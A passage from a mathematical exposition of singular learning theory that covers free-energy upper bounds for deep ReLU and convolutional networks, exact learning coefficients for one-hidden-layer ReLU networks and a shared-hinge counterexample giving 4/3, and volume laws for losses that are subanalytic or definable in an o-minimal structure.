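where S is the entropy of y given x and C does not depend on n. If the inputs are bounded, or never negative, the coefficient is half the number of parameters in the true network:

lambda_ReLU = d*/2 = (1/2) × the sum of H*_k (H*_(k-1) + 1) over k = 2, ..., N*.

For general inputs it is

lambda_ReLU = d*/2 + H*_3 (H_2 - H*_2)/2.

The extra term adds 1/2 for every weight that leads from a surplus unit in the first hidden layer to one of the H*_3 units that matter in the next layer. Neither formula contains N. (The paper describes the general formula as half the true parameter count, but that description fits only the formula for bounded or nonnegative inputs.)

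### Removing the randomness

The free energy is the sample's own entropy term, with mean nS, plus minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(-n K_n(w)) against the prior. The second part is a concave function of the random function K_n. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a concave function is at most its value at the mean, and the mean of K_n is K. Therefore

E[F_n] ≤ nS - log of the integral of exp(-nK(w)) phi(w) dw.

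This holds for every n and replaces the entire random stage of Watanabe's proof. In the one-parameter normal model from the first section, the exact free energy lies below the deterministic expression by xi_n^2/2, which has mean 1/2. Jensen's inequality therefore overestimates the mean free energy by only 1/2 and does not change the coefficient of log n.

Watanabe had already used the inequality in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* to prove the upper bound in his original theorem. He remarks that this bound needs neither a compact parameter set nor his condition on the radius of convergence of the log likelihood's Taylor series. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove only the upper bound. The lower bound needs a separate argument, which bounds the noise K_n - K relative to the square root of K over all parameters at once. For a ReLU network, the lower bound is the harder one to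 prove because the noise can be rough even where K is analytic, as it was for the unit with a free slope.

### Choosing where to integrate

Because the integrand is positive, restricting the integral to part of the parameter set keeps the upper bound valid, though it may loosen it. Nagayasu and Watanabe restrict it to a region where K is at most a constant divided by n. In each hidden layer that the true network also has, they set aside as many units as the true network has there. In each surplus layer, they set aside as many as the true network has in its last hidden layer. We call these units carriers because they carry the signal, and we call all other hidden units surplus.

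A surplus unit beyond the first hidden layer receives only outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for any data, so its outgoing weights can take any value. A surplus unit in the first hidden layer receives the data directly. Negative weights and a negative bias still make its output zero if the data are never negative, and a sufficiently negative bias does so if the data are bounded. But if an input can be arbitrarily negative, a negative weight turns it into a large positive signal. For general inputs the proof therefore leaves these units active and requires their weights to the next layer's carriers to lie within n^(-1/2) of zero. This requirement adds the extra term to the general formula.

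In the layers that the true network also has, the proof keeps the carriers' weights and biases within n^(-1/2) of the true values. The surplus layers are easiest to follow with a single nonnegative signal h. A carrier with positive weight p and positive bias r outputs max(0, ph + r) = ph + r, because ph + r is never negative. If the true output layer computes ah + c, the model's output layer can compute the same from ph + r with weight a/p and bias c - ar/p. So p and r can range over fixed intervals, and only the output weight and bias have to be within n^(-1/2) of particular values, which depend on p and r. With several carriers, p becomes a matrix, which the proof takes to be the identity plus small positive entries. Such a matrix is invertible, so the output layer can undo the product of these matrices over all surplus layers. Surplus layers therefore don't increase the number of parameters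 that have to be accurate.

### Bounding K and counting parameters

ReLU never increases distances: |max(0, s) - max(0, t)| is at most |s - t|. The difference between the carriers and the true units in layer k is therefore at most the sum of

- the error in the weights times the size of the incoming signal,
- the error in the biases,
- the size of the true weights times the difference in layer k-1.

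There is no difference at the input, and all the errors in weights and biases are of order n^(-1/2), so by induction over the layers, the model's output at x differs from the true output by at most c n^(-1/2) (|x| + 1) for some constant c. K is half the mean square of this difference, so it is at most a constant divided by n if the inputs have a finite mean square.

So exp(-nK) is at least some positive constant throughout the region. If the prior density is also bounded away from zero there, the integral is at least a constant times the volume of the region. Each parameter that has to be accurate contributes a factor n^(-1/2) to this volume, and each of the others contributes a constant factor. With bounded or nonnegative inputs, d* parameters have to be accurate, so the volume is proportional to n^(-d*/2). The negative logarithm of the integral is therefore at most (d*/2) log n plus a constant,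 which completes the proof.

The proof bounds K above by a quadratic function whose sublevel sets have volumes that are easy to compute, so it doesn't need to resolve any singularities. The bound holds even if K has kinks, but it can be loose. For example, when two student units share one teacher unit, K grows only cubically in some directions, so a quadratic bound overestimates it.

### A worked example

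Suppose that the true network has two inputs, one hidden layer of width 2 and one output. The hidden layer has 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 parameters and the output has 3, so d* = 9 and d*/2 = 4.5. A model with one hidden layer of width 100 has 401 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have a learning coefficient of 200.5. For bounded inputs the bound is 4.5. For general inputs the 98 weights from the surplus units to the output must also be close to zero, which adds 49 and gives 53.5. (When the truth has only one hidden layer, the region defined in the paper leaves these weights free, which is a slip, but the formula counts them.)

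Adding nine more hidden layers of width 100 raises the parameter count to 91,301. Half of that is 45,650.5, but the bound for bounded inputs is still 4.5.

The constant C, however, does grow. Each added layer has 98 surplus units, 882 in all. For such a unit to be dead, its bias and its weights from the two carriers below it must all be negative. Under a symmetric prior with independent parameters, this has probability 1/8. These units alone therefore add 882 log 8, or about 1,834, to the bound, while 4.5 log n is only about 62 at a million data points. The true free energy may be well below the bound, but at this sample size the theorem does not show that the surplus layers add little to it.

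The coefficient 4.5 can be lowered, even for a model no larger than the truth. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling gives each of the two true units one direction along which K stays at zero. If the region extends along both, it has to shrink in only seven of the nine directions, and the same proof gives 3.5.

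The figure of 53.5 is even looser for standard Gaussian inputs. A surplus unit with a bias between -2 and -1 and an incoming weight vector no longer than (2 log n)^(-1/2) fires only when a standard normal variable exceeds (2 log n)^(1/2). Its mean squared output is then below 1/n, so its outgoing weight need not be small. The allowed weight vectors fill a disc with area proportional to 1/log n, so the unit adds log log n plus a constant to the bound, instead of the (1/2) log n in the general formula. The coefficient of log n falls back to 4.5, with 98 log log n added to the bound. The general formula is still useful for inputs with much heavier tails, where this argument fails.

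In a ReLU network with hidden biases and bounded inputs, dead units keep the coefficient from rising with width, but in tanh networks it can rise. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) considers tanh networks without biases whose true function is zero. With one input and one output, he cites an exact coefficient close to half the square root of the width. It is 5 at width 100 and 10 at width 400. For larger numbers of inputs and outputs, he proves an upper bound that also grows more slowly than the width. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and width 10,000, the bound is about 13,737, while half the number of parameters is a million.

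### Limits of the bound

The proof shows that V(c/n) is at least a constant times n^(-lambda_ReLU) for some constant c. If the volume law holds, the learning coefficient is at most lambda_ReLU. The proof does not establish the volume law or give a lower bound on the coefficient. It also doesn't determine the multiplicity, because the region's volume is a power of n with no logarithmic factor. For networks with one hidden layer, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives exact coefficients after removing the dead units.

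The consequences for prediction also need care. The expected generalization error depends on how much E[F_n] grows at each step, which an upper bound on E[F_n] does not control. Nagayasu and Watanabe accordingly say that E[G_n] is at most lambda_ReLU/n + o(1/n) if it has an asymptotic expansion. Without that assumption one can still add up the steps:

E[G_0] + E[G_1] + ... + E[G_(n-1)] = E[F_n] - nS ≤ lambda_ReLU log n + C.

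So if a is greater than lambda_ReLU, E[G_n] cannot stay above a/n for all large n, but it may still exceed a/n at occasional sample sizes. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* instead inserts d*/2 into a direct, high-probability bound on the excess risk for ReLU regression and two-class classification with logistic loss.

The most restrictive assumption is that a ReLU network generated the data. Nagayasu and Watanabe suggest that the inequality still holds if some parameter comes within o(1/n) of the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a fixed model and a fixed truth, however, the smallest divergence does not depend on n, so it is o(1/n) only if it is zero. If it is not zero, the model has to grow with n to meet the condition, and C generally grows with the model.

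Part of the proof carries over to an unrealizable truth, since Jensen's inequality holds with nL(w0) in place of nS. But K then contains a term linear in the change of output, the mean product of this change and the error that remains at w0. With a Lipschitz argument, keeping K below a constant multiple of 1/n now requires parameters accurate to within 1/n, where n^(-1/2) was enough before. For bounded inputs, the resulting bound has a coefficient of d* instead of d*/2, where d* is the size of a smaller network that computes the best approximation. This bound is much weaker but still independent of the number of surplus layers.

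### Convolutional networks and skip connections

*Free Energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (2023), by the same authors, extends the method to image classifiers with bounded inputs. A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. The model uses a separate 3-by-3 kernel for each pair of input and output channels. After several such layers with ReLU, the network averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages to fully connected layers. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later layer's ReLU.

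Without skip connections, surplus convolutional layers raise the bound. If the last true convolutional layer has H* channels, each surplus layer adds (9H* + 1)H*/2, which is 19 for two channels. A 3 by 3 kernel generally blurs the image, and a later 3 by 3 kernel cannot undo the blur exactly. The proof therefore requires every kernel on the signal's path to be close to the identity kernel, which copies its own channel and ignores the neighbouring positions. The published formula mistakenly uses the model's number of channels instead of H*. The proof uses H*, as does Nagayasu's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network* (2023).

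With skip connections, the bound is again d*/2, however many surplus layers there are. The convolutional layers inside a surplus block output zero, and the signal reaches the end of the block through the skip connection. The paper's proof gives the layer at the end of the block negative biases, which would clip the signal. Positive biases avoid this because they only add constants, which the fully connected layers can subtract. The number of essential parameters stays the same. The argument requires at least one layer inside the block that can output zero before the signal rejoins.

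According to the thesis, fully connected ReLU networks and convolutional ones with skip connections were the only models then known whose generalization error depends, in this sense, only on the complexity of the truth. The evidence is again an upper bound, so Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* overstates the result when it lists convolutional ReLU networks among the models whose RLCTs "were found".

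Nagayasu and Watanabe also ran an experiment on 4 by 4 images with two classes. They trained a small network, used it as the truth, and sampled the posteriors of larger networks with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. With two surplus layers, n times the test error was 58.4 without skip connections and 15.6 with them, while the theoretical bounds were 51 and 13. This scaled error exceeded the bound in three of the five models. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute departures from the theory to slow convergence of the sampler.

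The comparison between the two architectures is weaker than it looks. Each skip connection in the experiment spans a single convolutional layer, so there is no inner layer to shut off, and the proof does not give the bound of 13. A convolutional layer with such a skip connection computes the same function as an ordinary one with the identity kernel added to its kernels. The two architectures therefore represent the same functions, with some weights shifted by 1. The prior on the weights has a standard deviation of 100, so this shift barely changes it, and the exact Bayesian predictions should be almost the same. The gap between 58.4 and 15.6 must therefore come mostly from the sampler.

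## Three-layer ReLU networks: exact coefficients by dividing the input space

The upper bound for deep networks uses a simple function that lies above K, but finding the exact coefficient also requires a function below K. For networks with one hidden layer, which Aoyagi calls three-layer because she counts the input and output, she looks for a single function that bounds K from both sides, up to constant factors. The problem was open until recently. In the fiscal 2023 report on her research grant, *機械学習理論における特異空間の幾何学的構造とその応用* (listed in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research), she wrote that nothing was yet known about how ReLU's missing derivative affects the learning coefficient.

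### The comparison principle

Suppose that near the optimal set some function H satisfies c1 H ≤ K ≤ c2 H, with positive constants c1 and c2. Wherever K is below e, H is below e/c1, and wherever H is below e/c2, K is below e. The volume functions therefore satisfy

V_H(e/c2) ≤ V_K(e) ≤ V_H(e/c1).

If H obeys the volume law with exponent lambda and multiplicity m, then to leading order both outer terms are constant multiples of e^lambda (log 1/e)^(m-1). So K has the same lambda and m, provided K obeys a volume law. H can be analytic even if K is not, in which case resolution of singularities applies to H.

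The proviso is needed because the function K = w^2 (1 + 0.1 sin(log|w|)) lies between 0.9 w^2 and 1.1 w^2, but V(e)/e^(1/2) oscillates without converging as e goes to 0. The oscillation matters little for the deterministic stage of Watanabe's proof. The integral of exp(-nK) still lies between the integrals of exp(-c2 nH) and exp(-c1 nH), so minus its logarithm is lambda log n - (m-1) log log n plus a bounded amount.

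Bounds on K do not control the noise, as in the example of the unit with a free slope and inputs on [-1, 1], so the random stage does not follow from them. Jensen's inequality still turns the comparison into an upper bound on the mean free energy.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves a version in which H is a sum of squares f_1^2 + ... + f_k^2 of analytic functions. The coefficient then depends only on the ideal that the f's generate, which is the set of all combinations g_1 f_1 + ... + g_k f_k with analytic g's, so we can replace the f's with any simpler list that generates the same ideal. For a model with finitely many outcomes, each with positive true probability, the f's can be the differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For example, if the model is a coin that lands heads with probability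 1/2 + w1 w2 and the true coin is fair, then K = -(1/2) log(1 - 4 w1^2 w2^2). This is comparable to (w1 w2)^2, which is enough to give lambda = 1/2 and m = 2.

Lin assumes that K itself is analytic. The volume argument above doesn't use this assumption, so for ReLU networks it is enough to find analytic f's.

### From an integral to a sum of squares

Aoyagi's network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs:

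output(x) = the sum over i of a_i max(0, w_i·x + b_i),

where a_i is the vector of the M weights that lead out of unit i. The output has normal noise, and some parameter of the model reproduces the truth. The goal is the local learning coefficient at such a parameter.

The hinge of unit i is the set of inputs where w_i·x + b_i = 0. If x is one-dimensional, the hinge is a point, and if x has N dimensions, it is a hyperplane. The hinges divide the input space into cells, and each unit is either on or off throughout a cell. The network's output on a cell is the sum of a_i (w_i·x + b_i) over the units that are on, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in x. Aoyagi writes K as a sum of integrals of the squared error over the cells with positive volume.

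Her Theorem 3 then replaces the integrals with sums of squares. Let h be a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend continuously on the parameters, and let X be a fixed region of positive volume. The integral of h^2 over X lies between two constant multiples of the sum of h's squared coefficients. This holds because the integral is a quadratic form in the coefficients, and its matrix depends only on X and the input density. The matrix is positive definite because a polynomial that vanishes on all of X has only zero coefficients. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the two constants.

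For h = c0 + c1 x and x uniform on [0, 1], the integral of h^2 is c0^2 + c0 c1 + c1^2/3, and the constants are about 0.066 and 1.27. They depend on the region. If we integrate over [0, t] instead, the lower constant is about t^3/12 for small t, so it goes to zero as the interval shrinks.

On a cell, the coefficients of the error are the entries of the matrix obtained by summing the products a_i (w_i, b_i) over the units that are on and subtracting the same sum for the true network. These entries are polynomials in the parameters, so if Theorem 3 applies on every cell, the comparison principle reduces the problem to algebra.

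### Dead units, groups and the linear-network formula

The next step removes the units that are dead at the true parameter and at every parameter near it. In Aoyagi's example the two inputs are nonnegative, and the hidden units receive x1 + x2 - 2 and -x1 - x2 - 1. The second unit is dead, so its parameters drop out of K.

The remaining units fall into groups. If only unit i switches between two neighbouring cells, subtracting the conditions for one cell from those for the other leaves a condition on a_i (w_i, b_i) alone. Units that switch together cannot be separated in this way, and the error for such a group depends only on the product of two matrices, one with the outgoing weights and one with the incoming weights and biases. This product is a linear network with one hidden layer, whose learning coefficient is known. Different groups have separate parameters, so their coefficients add.

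Theorem 6 states the result:

lambda = the sum over groups of lambda(M_i, H_i, N+1, r_i).

Here H_i is the number of units in group i, M_i is the number of outputs left for the group after the removals (normally M), and r_i is the rank of the group's matrix product at the truth. The 1 in N+1 accounts for the bias, which acts like the weight of an input that always equals 1. The multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of (m_i - 1) over the groups. The theorem does not include a rule for forming the groups, so the one given here is inferred from the subtraction step.

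Aoyagi's formula for linear networks covers any depth. For one hidden layer it takes a simpler form. Drop the index i, and let p = M - r, h = H - r and k = N + 1 - r be the amounts by which the three widths exceed the rank. Then

lambda(M, H, N+1, r) = r(M + N + 1 - r)/2 + D.

The first term is half the dimension of the set of M by N+1 matrices of rank r. The term D accounts for the spare width:

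- If the largest of p, h and k is at least the sum of the other two, D is half the product of the two smaller ones, and m = 1.
- Otherwise D = (2ph + 2hk + 2pk - p^2 - h^2 - k^2)/8. If p + h + k is odd, D is larger by 1/8 and m = 2 instead of 1.

When all three widths equal d and the rank is 0, this gives 3d^2/8 for even d and (3d^2 + 1)/8 for odd d. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, quotes the same values from earlier work by Aoyagi and Watanabe. Lau and colleagues tested their sampling estimator against the deep version, and the estimates agreed in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

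### Units with separate hinges

The smallest ReLU example is one active unit with one input and one output, a max(0, wx + b), whose hinge lies inside the data range. Suppose a and w are nonzero at the truth. Then M = H = 1, N + 1 = 2 and r = 1, so D = 0 and the formula gives lambda = 1.

A direct count gives the same coefficient. The function depends only on aw and ab, and both must be within about e^(1/2) of their true values to keep K below e. The parameter a can vary if w and b are rescaled to keep these products fixed. Removing this rescaling from the three parameters leaves two constrained directions, which contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1.

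Theorem 3 does not quite apply because it concerns a fixed region, and the hinge moves with the parameters. But the movement has a negligible effect on K. If aw and ab are off by order s, the strip between the true hinge and the new one has width of order s, and the error in the strip is at most of order s. The strip therefore adds a term of order s^3 to K, which is small compared with s^2.

With N inputs and M outputs, each active unit contributes (M + N)/2, and the contributions of units with separate hinges add. In the earlier example, where the true network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, the two units contribute 3 in total. An output bias, which Theorem 6 omits, contributes another 1/2. The sum, 3.5, equals the improved upper bound from the previous section. That bound is therefore the exact local coefficient at parameters where all surplus units are dead and stay dead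 under small changes.

Groups of several units can easily arise when no data fall between the hinges. Suppose the inputs lie in [0, 1] and [2, 3], and several units have different hinges between 1 and 2. These units are all off for inputs in [0, 1] and all on for inputs in [2, 3], and small changes in the parameters do not alter this. Theorem 3 then applies exactly, and with one output and r = 1, the group contributes 1 however many units it contains. The same is true of units that are on for all the data.

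### Two units with the same hinge

The situation is different if two units share a hinge inside the data range. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let the true function be max(0, x - b0) with b0 strictly between 0 and 1, and let the model be

a1 max(0, x - b1) + a2 max(0, x - b2).

The incoming weights are fixed at 1, which removes the rescaling directions and leaves lambda unchanged. In one case, the true parameter has b1 = b2 = b0 and positive a1 and a2 that sum to 1.

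At this parameter, the input space has two cells, with both units off below b0 and on above it. On the upper cell, the total slope and the total intercept must be correct. These are two conditions, so counting cells gives lambda = 1. The linear-network formula with M = 1, H = 2, N + 1 = 2 and r = 1 also gives 1.

Now separate the hinges by a gap t = b2 - b1. Compare the two units with a single merged unit A max(0, x - B), where A = a1 + a2 and B = (a1 b1 + a2 b2)/A. Below both hinges and above both hinges, the two outputs agree exactly. Between the hinges they differ by a tent-shaped function, which is zero at b1 and b2 and rises to a1 a2 |t|/A at B. The integral of the squared tent is its base times a third of its squared height. If the merged unit is exactly right, so that A = 1 and B = b0, this gives

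K = a1^2 a2^2 |t|^3 / 6.

With a1 = a2 = 1/2 and t = 0.1, K is about 0.00001, not zero, even though both conditions from the upper cell hold exactly.

In general, write u = A - 1 and v = B - b0 for the errors of the merged unit. The total error is the merged unit's error plus the tent, so K is at most a constant times u^2 + v^2 + |t|^3. For a bound in the other direction, look first at inputs well above b0. The tent is zero there, so K is at least a constant times u^2 + v^2. The tent itself is the total error minus the merged unit's error. The mean squares of both are at most a constant times K, so |t|^3 is too. Hence K lies between constant multiples of

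u^2 + v^2 + |t|^3.

The quantities u, v, t and a1 can serve as coordinates near the true parameter, and a1 is free. To keep K below e, u and v must be within about e^(1/2) of zero and t within about e^(1/3). The local learning coefficient is therefore

lambda = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3,

with multiplicity 1. At a million data points, the difference between 4/3 and 1 adds about 4.6 to the free energy penalty.

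This is the same value as for two student units, one teacher unit and Gaussian inputs in dimension 2, where the bias of the present model corresponds to the second input. Research on training independently supports the cubic term. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) considers two student units that tilt away from the teacher by the same angle theta on opposite sides, and the loss is of the order of a squared length error plus theta^3. The flat cubic directions also slow training. From small random initial weights, the loss after T steps of gradient descent is of order 1/T^3 with two or more students, but falls exponentially with one.

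Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, find the same contrast for units that compute an absolute value instead of a ReLU. A single student at a small angle delta from the teacher has a loss of order delta^2, while two students on opposite sides of the teacher can have a loss of order delta^3. They split the error into the error of an average neuron and a part due to mismatched activation patterns, which are much like the merged unit and the tent, respectively.

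### Why the derivation misses the cubic term

When t is not zero, a third cell of length |t| lies between the two hinges, with only one unit on. The cell vanishes at the truth, but the error in the polynomial's coefficients there does not, because the model's slope is a1 or a2 while the true slope is 0 or 1. Adding the squares of these errors to the sum with a constant weight would make the sum positive even at the true parameter, while leaving the cell out would lose the term |t|^3. Theorem 3 cannot supply the right weight because it assumes a fixed region, and its lower constant goes to zero as the region shrinks.

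The stated hypotheses of Theorem 6 do not exclude this case. Aoyagi assumes a realizable truth, inputs with a density, and a prior that is positive at the true parameter. Her removal rule applies only to dead units, and neither of these two is dead. Treating them as one group gives 1, or 2 if they are separate groups. No other grouping would give the correct value, since the linear-network formula yields only multiples of 1/8 for one hidden layer. The theorem therefore needs another hypothesis, for example that the active units have nonzero incoming weights and separate hinges that cross the interior of the data. Kurumadani credits Aoyagi with the learning coefficient for ReLU without this qualification.

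The condition on incoming weights matters because the formula can also overestimate the local coefficient. One example is the model a · max(0, wx + b) with inputs on [0, 1] and a true function of zero, at the parameter where a, w and b are all zero. Arbitrarily small negative values of w and b turn the unit off on all inputs, so a positive fraction of every neighbourhood is optimal and the local coefficient is 0. But small positive values turn the unit on, so the removal rule doesn't apply, and the formula treats the unit as linear and gives 1/2.

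Units that share a hinge and are active on the same side of it can always be merged into one, so this problem arises only in networks with surplus units. In the one-input model, each surplus unit at the same hinge adds one gap and raises the local coefficient by 1/3. A dead surplus unit adds nothing, and one with a separate hinge and zero outgoing weight adds 1/2. The discrepancy grows with the number of inputs, because two hinges in N dimensions can separate in N independent directions. For two units, the local coefficient is (N + 1)/2 + N/3, while counting cells gives (N + 1)/2. With 100 inputs, these values are about 83.8 and 50.5.

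The correction often doesn't change the global coefficient. If the prior allows one of the two units in the one-input model to die, the global coefficient is 1. Parameters with a dead unit attain this value, and no true parameter can have a lower one, since the slope and intercept above the hinge must always be right. But if the incoming weights are fixed at 1 and both hinges must stay inside the data range, no unit can die and the global coefficient is also 4/3. The correction matters mainly for local coefficients, the ones researchers estimate on trained networks.

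All of these figures are volume exponents. For the random stage, Aoyagi's paper relies on Watanabe's factorization of the log likelihood ratio, which requires analyticity. In the shared-hinge model the noise looks harmless. The gaps that matter at sample size n are of order n^(-1/3), so about n^(2/3) data points lie between the hinges, and the tent contributes order 1 to both signal and noise. One would therefore expect a penalty of (4/3) log n near such a parameter.

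### Deeper networks and softmax outputs

Aoyagi defines the cells for ReLU networks of any depth, one layer at a time. On a fixed cell, the network is a deep linear network of the active units. She states that the coefficient of K equals that of an ideal built from the corresponding products of weight matrices. This reduction again depends on applying Theorem 3 to cells that move. She gives no explicit coefficient for more than one hidden layer, where units in one layer feed several units in the next and the parameters no longer separate into independent groups.

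Her explicit result for deep networks is for linear units with biases. Together, the hidden-layer biases only add a constant vector to the output, which the output bias can absorb. The coefficient therefore equals that of the network without biases plus 1/2 for each output. Her conclusion that the coefficient decreases as layers are added also relies on her earlier work on linear networks. For deep ReLU networks, the upper bound in the previous section does not depend on the number of surplus layers, but it does not show that the coefficient decreases.

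More recent work also does not settle the case of ReLU networks. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves, for analytic losses, that the local coefficient is at least half the rank of the Hessian. Its experiments include ReLU networks with one and five hidden layers, at parameters where the output is zero, and according to the paper, the results do not clearly support the inequality. The inequality requires only that K have continuous second derivatives near the minimum, because K then grows at least quadratically in as many directions as the rank, which limits the volume of the region where K is small. At parameters where a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, K can lack continuous second derivatives.

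Softmax turns M outputs y_1, ..., y_M into probabilities proportional to exp(y_1), ..., exp(y_M). Adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences y_i - y_1 matter. Aoyagi proves in the last theorem of her paper that a network with softmax has the same learning coefficient as one with these M - 1 differences as its outputs. An active ReLU unit with a separate hinge therefore contributes (M - 1 + N)/2 instead of (M + N)/2.

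Her model adds normal noise to the vector of probabilities, whereas a classifier usually draws a class from it. The comparison principle also covers the usual classifier. If the outputs are bounded, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability vectors lies between constant multiples of their squared distance, so the volume exponent is the same.

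## Losses made of finitely many analytic pieces: volumes of subanalytic and o-minimal sets

The comparison principle gives the learning coefficient of a ReLU loss only if K obeys a volume law. For an analytic K, resolution of singularities guarantees one. A ReLU loss is analytic on each of finitely many pieces, but that alone does not guarantee a volume law. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the empirical loss of a network with piecewise analytic activations is analytic on a set large enough for studying gradient descent, but lambda depends on how K approaches zero. The function exp(-1/w^2), for example, is analytic everywhere except at w = 0, where the volume law fails. The loss must also behave well at the edges of its pieces, as globally subanalytic functions do, and for them the volume law is a theorem.

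### Semialgebraic, subanalytic and o-minimal

A semialgebraic set is the solution set of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A function is semialgebraic if its graph is. The graph of max(0, t) consists of two half-lines, so ReLU is semialgebraic. Sums, products and compositions of semialgebraic functions are semialgebraic, so the output of a ReLU network is a semialgebraic function of the inputs and parameters jointly.

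Globally subanalytic sets form a larger class, because their definitions may also use restricted analytic functions, which are analytic on a neighbourhood of the box [-1, 1]^d and set to zero outside the box. The exponential, the sine and the Gaussian density are therefore globally subanalytic on a compact interval, but not on the whole line. Opris (2022) recalls in *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* that this class is polynomially bounded, meaning that no function of one variable in it eventually outgrows every power. This excludes the exponential, and also the Gaussian density, because its reciprocal outgrows every power. The sine is excluded because it has infinitely many isolated zeros.

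An o-minimal structure is a family of sets that contains the semialgebraic sets, is closed under logical operations, and whose members on the real line are all finite unions of points and intervals. Functions whose graphs belong to the family are called definable. The semialgebraic sets and the globally subanalytic sets are both examples, and both remain o-minimal after adding the exponential function on the whole line. *Introduction to o-minimal structures and an application to neural network learning* (Tressl, 2015) proves that the domain of a definable function of one variable splits into finitely many points and intervals, with the function constant or strictly monotone on each interval. This excludes w^2 (1 + 0.1 sin(log|w|)), because its ratio to w^2 would also have to be definable, but that ratio oscillates infinitely often as w goes to 0.

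Softmax belongs to the second class or the third, depending on its domain. It is globally subanalytic on a compact set, but requires the exponential on the whole line if its inputs are unbounded. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, check most of the usual building blocks in this way. Convolution, max pooling and the standard normalization layers are semialgebraic, and attention requires only the exponential. Sinusoidal position encodings are definable in an o-minimal structure on a bounded range of positions, but with unbounded trainable frequencies they can fall outside every such structure.

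### Integrals of subanalytic functions

V(e) is an integral, and integrating a function can give one outside its class. For example, 1/t is semialgebraic, but its integral from 1 to x is log x, which is not even globally subanalytic. Surprisingly, logarithms are all one has to add to the globally subanalytic functions to express their integrals.

Jean-Marie Lion and Jean-Philippe Rolin proved a first version in 1998. In 2000, with Georges Comte, they proved that if a family of sets depends on parameters in a globally subanalytic way and the volumes are finite, then the volume, as a function of the parameters, is a finite sum of products of globally subanalytic functions and logarithms of positive ones. Functions of this form are now called constructible. Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions*, proved that the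 integral of a constructible function over some of its variables is again constructible, so repeated integration introduces no new functions other than logarithms. In the first section's example, K = w1^2 w2^2 is a polynomial, and its volume function V(e) = e^(1/2) (1 + (1/2) log(1/e)) contains a logarithm.

### The volume law and its consequence for the free energy

Let K and the prior density be globally subanalytic on a compact parameter set. The prior can be, for example, uniform on a box or a Gaussian truncated to a box. Assume that the set where K is below e has positive prior probability for every e > 0. The volume law then follows in three steps.

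1. Take the function of (e, w) that equals the prior density where K(w) < e and zero elsewhere. It is globally subanalytic.

2. Its integral over w is V(e), which is therefore a constructible function of the single variable e.

3. Constructible functions of one variable have a simple form near zero. According to Kaiser and Ruppert (2017), in *Asymptotics of parameterized exponential integrals given by Brownian motion*, such a function is a finite sum of terms P_j(e) (log e)^j, where each P_j is a convergent series in powers of e^(1/q) for some whole number q, with at most finitely many negative powers.

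Since V(e) is positive and at most 1, its leading term must be c e^lambda (log 1/e)^(m-1), where c > 0, lambda is a nonnegative rational number, and m is a positive integer. If lambda = 0, then m = 1 because V(e) is bounded, and V(e) tends to a positive constant, as for a dead unit. If V(e) tends to 0, then lambda > 0, because the expansion contains no negative powers of the logarithm.

As the first section showed, the deterministic stage of Watanabe's proof requires only the volume law. That stage therefore works without analyticity, the integral of exp(-nK) has its usual leading term, and lambda remains rational.

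The series for V(e) converges, but the series for the integral generally does not, although this does not affect its leading term. For K = w/(1-w) and w uniform on [0, 1/2], V(e) = 2(e - e^2 + e^3 - ...) for e < 1. Integration turns e^k into k!/n^k, and the factorials make the series diverge for every n. Kaiser and Ruppert found the same behaviour for the probability that a Brownian motion, started at the origin, lies in a globally subanalytic set at a small time t. Up to a power of t, that probability is the integral of exp(-nK) over the set, with K = |x|^2/2 and n = 1/t.

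Whether lambda is rational depends on the class of functions K belongs to. Let K = |w|^r with r = √2, which makes K definable once the exponential is available. Under a uniform prior on [-1, 1], V(e) = e^(1/r), so the volume law holds with the irrational exponent lambda = 1/r. In *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions*, Cluckers, Comte and colleagues (2023) allow arbitrary real powers of subanalytic functions alongside the logarithms, and prove that this larger class is also closed under integration. They extend the integral of K^z, the zeta function of the first section, meromorphically to the whole complex plane.

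### Which networks the law covers

K is semialgebraic when the model is a ReLU network of any depth, the truth is another ReLU network, and the inputs are uniform on a box. For fixed parameters, the box splits into polyhedra, and the squared error is a polynomial in x on each one. The corners of the polyhedra are rational functions of the parameters as long as the pattern of faces stays the same. K is therefore a rational function on each of finitely many semialgebraic pieces of parameter space. Because K is semialgebraic, the volume law assumed in the comparison principle holds here.

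Transformers with a finite vocabulary and a fixed context length are even easier, because they have finitely many possible inputs and the average over inputs is a finite sum. If the parameters are bounded and the activation is ReLU, K is globally subanalytic for the usual cross-entropy loss. The volume argument doesn't require the truth to be realizable, so the law holds for whatever distribution produced the text. But the law covers only the deterministic stage, and the random stage can behave differently when the truth is unrealizable.

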